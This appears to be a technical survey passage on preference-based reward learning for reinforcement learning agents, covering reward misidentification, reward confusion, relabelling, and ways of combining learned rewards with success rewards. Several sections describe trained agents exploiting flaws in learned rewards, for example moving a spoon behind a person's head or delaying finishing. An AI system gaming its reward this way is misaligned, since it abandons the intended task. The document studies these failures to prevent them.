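Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and the learned reward model matches this reward but adds 0.1 at every step. An agent that reaches the goal in 5 steps gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while one that wanders for 50 steps without reaching it gets 5, so training favours wandering. If the model instead subtracts 0.1 at every step, the totals are 0.5 and −5, and training favours reaching the goal.

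Comparisons of equally long clips reveal neither error, because the constant changes both clips' total rewards equally. The size of the constant therefore depends on arbitrary factors such as the network's starting weights.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* normalised the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. Subtracting the mean can still leave an agent with more reward for hovering near the goal than for reaching it. Suppose a model gives 0 for an aimless step, 0.5 for a step spent hovering beside the goal and 1 for reaching it, and that these make up 80%, 19% and 1% of the data. The mean is 0.105, so after subtraction hovering earns 0.395 a step and reaching the goal earns 0.895. Three steps of hovering then earn more than finishing. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this, because it scales every reward equally. If the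 mean covers only recent behaviour, the reward for hovering shrinks as the agent hovers more, but then the reward for the same step keeps changing.

In SORS, Memarian and colleagues limit the scale of the reward differently. They compute it from four features between −1 and 1, using a weight vector of length 1, which keeps it between −2 and 2. These limits still allow a constant of 0.1. However, SORS compares whole trajectories, so its labels carry some information about the constant when the trajectories differ in length. Another remedy is to give every episode the same length, so that a constant adds the same total to each.

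### High accuracy, wrong behaviour

Other errors depend on what the agent does. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied *reward misidentification*, in which a reward model orders held-out pairs well but produces poor behaviour when an agent trains on it.

Their main tests used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm's fingertip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task they took a competent policy, made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, and recorded 324 trajectories. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of these trajectories. The test pairs came from 60 separate trajectories.

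The table compares agents trained on the learned reward with agents trained on the true reward. Each figure is an average over three runs. In cells with two figures, the first is for the agent trained on the learned reward.

| Task | Held-out pairs ordered correctly | Return under the learned reward | Return under the true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
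| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The third column shows that agents who did badly at the task earned more of the learned reward than the competent agents did, so the fault was in the reward, not in the training.

In the feeding task, almost all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of their closeness. If the mouth is at 0 and the spoon is at −10, −5 or 0 centimetres, a reward equal to the spoon's position and a reward equal to minus its distance from the mouth are identical. At +10, behind the person's head, the first reward is 10 and the second is −10. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head, and even behind it.

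The problem does not always occur. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the learned reward was badly wrong when trained on 780 preference pairs but roughly right with 7,140 or more. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

### Distractors, wrong labels and missing information

Irrelevant inputs make misidentification more likely. Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. In the training data, faster movement went with slightly higher reward. A small coefficient on speed does little harm at the speeds in that data. For example, a coefficient of 0.01 adds at most 0.1 a step if speeds stay below 10, but it adds 2 a step if the arm spins at a speed of 200. The trained arm folded up and spun. Removing irrelevant inputs improved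 its performance almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, because the misused input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was relevant.

Tien and colleagues also tried four of B-Pref's imperfect teachers. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high but the agents' performance fell sharply, even though the teacher that sampled its choices from the Bradley–Terry model mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. In one comparison, reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

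In the feeding task, the damage occurred on the states the agents visited during reinforcement learning. On those states, the model trained on noisy labels was farther from the true reward than the one trained on perfect labels, with distances of 0.164 and 0.130 on the EPIC measure. On the states used for reward learning, the model trained on noisy labels was closer, with distances of 0.136 and 0.165.

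The teacher that skips pairs of poor clips also did harm, although it sometimes beat the perfect oracle in B-Pref's experiments. The results may differ because B-Pref's agents kept getting new labels, while Tien and colleagues fitted the reward once. A reward model trained without comparisons between failures has little information about how bad each one is, and with a sparse reward most early pairs consist of two failures.

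Missing information harms a learned reward more than noise does. When the reward model for the feeding task received no data about where the food was, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited view, so only the reward model needed the missing information. With full information, agents trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time, well above the 60% in the table, probably because this experiment used a larger reward network, which helped on this task.

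In the scratching task, using more pairs, a larger network or perfect labels, or removing irrelevant inputs, failed to fix the learned reward. Success requires the tool to touch the target, to have moved far enough since the last contact and not to press too hard, and the network didn't learn this combination from the raw measurements. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that indicates a successful scratch. For a sparse-reward task, such an input is close to the success signal, so an engineer who has a success detector should consider giving its output to the reward model as well as using it to label trajectories.

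### Breaking a misleading correlation

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks to study the same failure, which they call *reward confusion*. In one, an agent must walk to a goal cell while carrying a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In attempts that go straight to the goal and stop, still water predicts success perfectly, so a reward model can learn to reward standing still. In three other tasks, the goal has a typical position or colour in 90% of training episodes but not in the test.

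IMPEC, the proposed remedy, builds a ranked list like LiRE's but selects each new trajectory by estimating how much learning its rank would reduce uncertainty about the reward network's weights. An attempt that stops in the wrong cell is a good choice because a reward for still water and a reward for reaching the goal would rank it differently. Once it is in the list, it provides a preference label against every successful attempt.

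With the same number of comparisons, average returns rose from 8.7 to 17.7 on a task with lava to avoid, and from 3.5 to 7.2 on a version where the goal moves. They barely changed on a key-fetching task, from 10.6 to 11.5, and every method did badly at finding a door. The averages mostly reflect how many of the five runs learned the wrong goal. Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong, and warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to wrong labels. Selecting individual pairs by a similar criterion often did no better than the baseline, which suggests that the ranked list matters.

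IMPEC can choose only from existing trajectories. If every recorded agent that stops does so at the goal, no ranking of those recordings can show whether people prefer stopping at the goal or stopping anywhere.

### Optimisation leaves the ranked data behind

An agent trained on a reward model looks for behaviour with high predicted reward, which includes behaviour whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar behaviours are equally good and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The behaviour with the highest predicted reward will on average have an error of about +3.2. A test on randomly chosen behaviours would find no bias, because it wouldn't select for high predicted reward as the agent does.

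Tien and colleagues measured how far agents moved from the ranked data by training a classifier to distinguish the agents' states and actions from those in the data. They used its output to estimate the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the feeding task, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward model had full information and 45.7 when the model had no information about the food.

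Tien and colleagues tried to penalise unfamiliar behaviour by subtracting a classifier's estimate of how unfamiliar it was from the reward. This didn't help with weights from 0.01 to 10. They think the agent exploited errors in the classifier too, because the classifier stayed fixed during training.

The alternative is to ask people to compare examples of the new behaviour. If the spoon goes behind the head, a single comparison with a proper feeding attempt contradicts the signed-difference reward. In Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE experiments, a simulated walker trained on its benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score while using only one leg. With 200 comparisons from a human trainer, it learned to walk on both. Ibarz and colleagues' results with frozen reward models also suggest that comparisons of new behaviour are needed.

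Adding new comparisons during training doesn't always help. Tien and colleagues also ran 50 rounds in which they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them against each other and the original data, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed low, but the policy still performed poorly. By the end, the new pairs outnumbered the original ones by at least three to one for every starting dataset, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain the failure. They had fully trained the reward model and policy before the first round, and the later updates may have been too small to undo what both had learned.

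*REBEL* (Chakraborty, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2023) argues that reward learning should account for the policy that produces the data. It adds a term to the training objective that favours rewards under which the current policy earns a high return. This term is meant to stop the reward from changing too abruptly. On a simulated walking task, the paper reports reaching a given return with up to 70% less experience than PEBBLE.

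The added term raises the reward for whatever the agent currently does, which makes it harder to correct an agent that has found a loophole. It also encourages the learned reward to include a positive constant at every step, because that increases the policy's return without affecting comparisons between clips of equal length. The constant is harmless in the walking task, where every episode has the same length, but in a task that ends on success it could teach the agent to delay finishing.

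### Old experience and new rewards

Asking new questions means updating the reward model during training. This is a problem for many efficient algorithms, including SAC, which store each step with its reward in a *replay buffer* and learn from it repeatedly, because the stored rewards are out of date once the reward model changes.

Suppose the replay buffer contains 1,000 copies of a step. The agent recorded 900 of them when the reward model gave the step 0.5, and the other 100 after a correction lowered the reward to −0.2. The average stored reward is still 0.43, so the agent keeps repeating a step that the judge has rejected.

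Christiano and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using algorithms that learn mainly from recent experience, but with these the agent needs far more practice. PEBBLE instead recalculates the stored rewards, which is called *relabelling*. This takes some computation but no new practice or answers from the judge. On the four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons, relabelling improved performance significantly even without PEBBLE's initial exploration. *PRIMT* (2025), which collects its preferences from AI models, still uses relabelling.

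Relabelling corrects the stored rewards immediately, but the agent learned its estimates of future return from the old ones, so those estimates take longer to adjust. A more stable reward model reduces this problem. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) measures how much the predicted reward for each stored step varies between updates, both in PEBBLE and in a version whose reward model also learns how states follow one another. The paper concludes that greater stability partly explains the second version's better performance, and that the benefit is largest when preferences are scarce.

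### Replacing, adding or shaping

The harm from a wrong reward also depends on how the agent uses it. Suppose correct feeding earns a reward of 10, and a reward model wrongly gives 0.5 for every step with the spoon behind the head.

If the learned reward *replaces* the original one, an agent that spends 50 steps behind the head earns 25, and nothing in its reward reveals the mistake. But the learned reward has to replace the original when the judge's preferences are the only description of the task, as in Christiano and colleagues' backflip task.

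If an engineer *adds* the learned reward to the success reward with a weight of 0.1, the same 50 steps earn 2.5, so feeding the person is still better. With a weight of 1, feeding the person is no longer better. Adding the rewards therefore preserves the true goal only if the engineer can bound the total learned reward in an episode. A smaller weight makes the reward safer but weakens its guidance.

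If the learned score is used as a *potential*, the robot gains 0.5 when the spoon arrives behind the head and loses it when the spoon moves away or the episode ends. Ignoring discounting, keeping the spoon there for 50 steps earns nothing extra. Adding a constant to the potential is also harmless. The optimal policies stay the same however wrong the learned score is.

Memarian and colleagues rejected potentials for SORS because their effect can wear off. This hardly matters once an agent succeeds regularly, since the success reward can then guide it, but it is a serious drawback before the first success. After enough practice, an agent that has only failed will have learned that all its attempts have the same shaped return, so the potential no longer gives it a reason to prefer the more promising failures. Replacing the original reward keeps the guidance, along with any errors in it. Their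 experiments tested only replacement, so they don't show how much guidance a potential would have lost.

A potential function or a bounded addition to the reward seems better for an agent that already succeeds sometimes. An agent that has never succeeded may need a lasting reward, which also requires a judge to keep checking the agent's behaviour.

### DenseReward: success as an anchor

*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned progress score to the success reward. The score comes from a vision-language model trained on about 27,000 robot episodes, including simulated collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects. The model learns from numerical progress labels instead of rankings, so the paper is evidence about how to use a learned reward, not how to learn one from comparisons.

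The failures matter for the same reason as in the feeding task. Without them, the model's average error in predicting progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.081 to 0.131. Even the full model was much less accurate outside simulation, with an error of 0.259 on footage of real robots.

In simulation, the robot acts in chunks of five steps, and each chunk earns

success reward + (5 / maximum episode length) × progress.

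The progress terms total at most 1 over an episode, the same as the reward for success, so without discounting a failure can never earn more than a success. But if success ends the episode, a slow success can earn more than a fast one, because the progress score, like the positive constant on every step, adds reward for each extra step. A robot that finishes halfway through with an average progress of 0.5 earns 1.25, while one that waits at a progress of 0.9 until the last moment earns almost 1.9.

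On the real robot, Fang and colleagues used a safer formula. Each chunk earned the progress score minus 1, except that the chunk that completed the task did not have the 1 subtracted. Because the score can't exceed 1, the policy never gains reward by waiting. At a progress of 0.9, for example, each chunk spent waiting earns −0.1.

In simulation, fine-tuning a pretrained policy with the progress score worked at least as well as fine-tuning with the success reward alone. On the real robot, the score raised the success rate from 60% to 80% for stacking cups and from 40% to 70% for putting a ball in a basket. Each method had ten attempts per task, so these gains are only two and three extra successes and could easily be due to chance. The real robot's learning algorithm also froze the pretrained policy and adjusted only its random input. This kept the robot close to behaviour it had learned from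 demonstrations and gave it less opportunity to exploit the score.

### VADAR: dense signals without a learned reward

Some tasks have intermediate goals that a program can check. In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) use these goals to train the *critic*, the network that estimates future return, and compare the result with rewards learned from preferences.

The critic learns a separate estimate for each subgoal, such as putting a kettle on a tray, from a reward of −1 per step until the robot completes the subgoal and a positive reward afterwards. The policy then maximises a weighted sum of the estimates for unfinished subgoals. Including later subgoals matters because a robot trained only on the current subgoal put the kettle where it left no room for the mug.

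For the preference-based alternative, Saxena and colleagues ranked trajectories by whether they succeeded. They also tried ranking by the sum of a dense reward, but that favoured longer trajectories, much as a positive constant reward would. They replaced the environment's reward with the learned one and relabelled the replay buffer after each update. A model trained only on successes couldn't score failures properly, so they added attempts from partly trained policies, for a total of about 500 trajectories per task.

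VADAR generally did better than the preference-based method, especially on long kitchen tasks, and was the only method whose training converged on the dishwasher-loading task. Since VADAR had the subgoals and the preference-based method didn't, Saxena and colleagues ran a fairer test with a separate preference-based reward for each subgoal. VADAR still did better on all four tasks. On arranging a tea set and loading the dishwasher, the preference-based rewards produced no improvement over the initial imitation policy. On soaking a pan, they led to faster learning at first but a lower final success rate than VADAR. Saxena and colleagues suspect that small errors in the reward models add up over a long task.

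The preference method discarded the success reward, so the comparison doesn't show whether preferences would have worked better if added to it. VADAR also needs a way to detect each subgoal, although on the pan task a vision-language model did this almost as well as the simulator.

One variant of VADAR used intermediate feedback only to train its critic. The critic learned about every subgoal, but the policy maximised only the estimate for the final one, so the robot had no subgoal bonuses to collect in place of finishing the task. The extra signals improved the critic's estimates, and the variant did much better on the kitchen tasks than training on the final goal alone.
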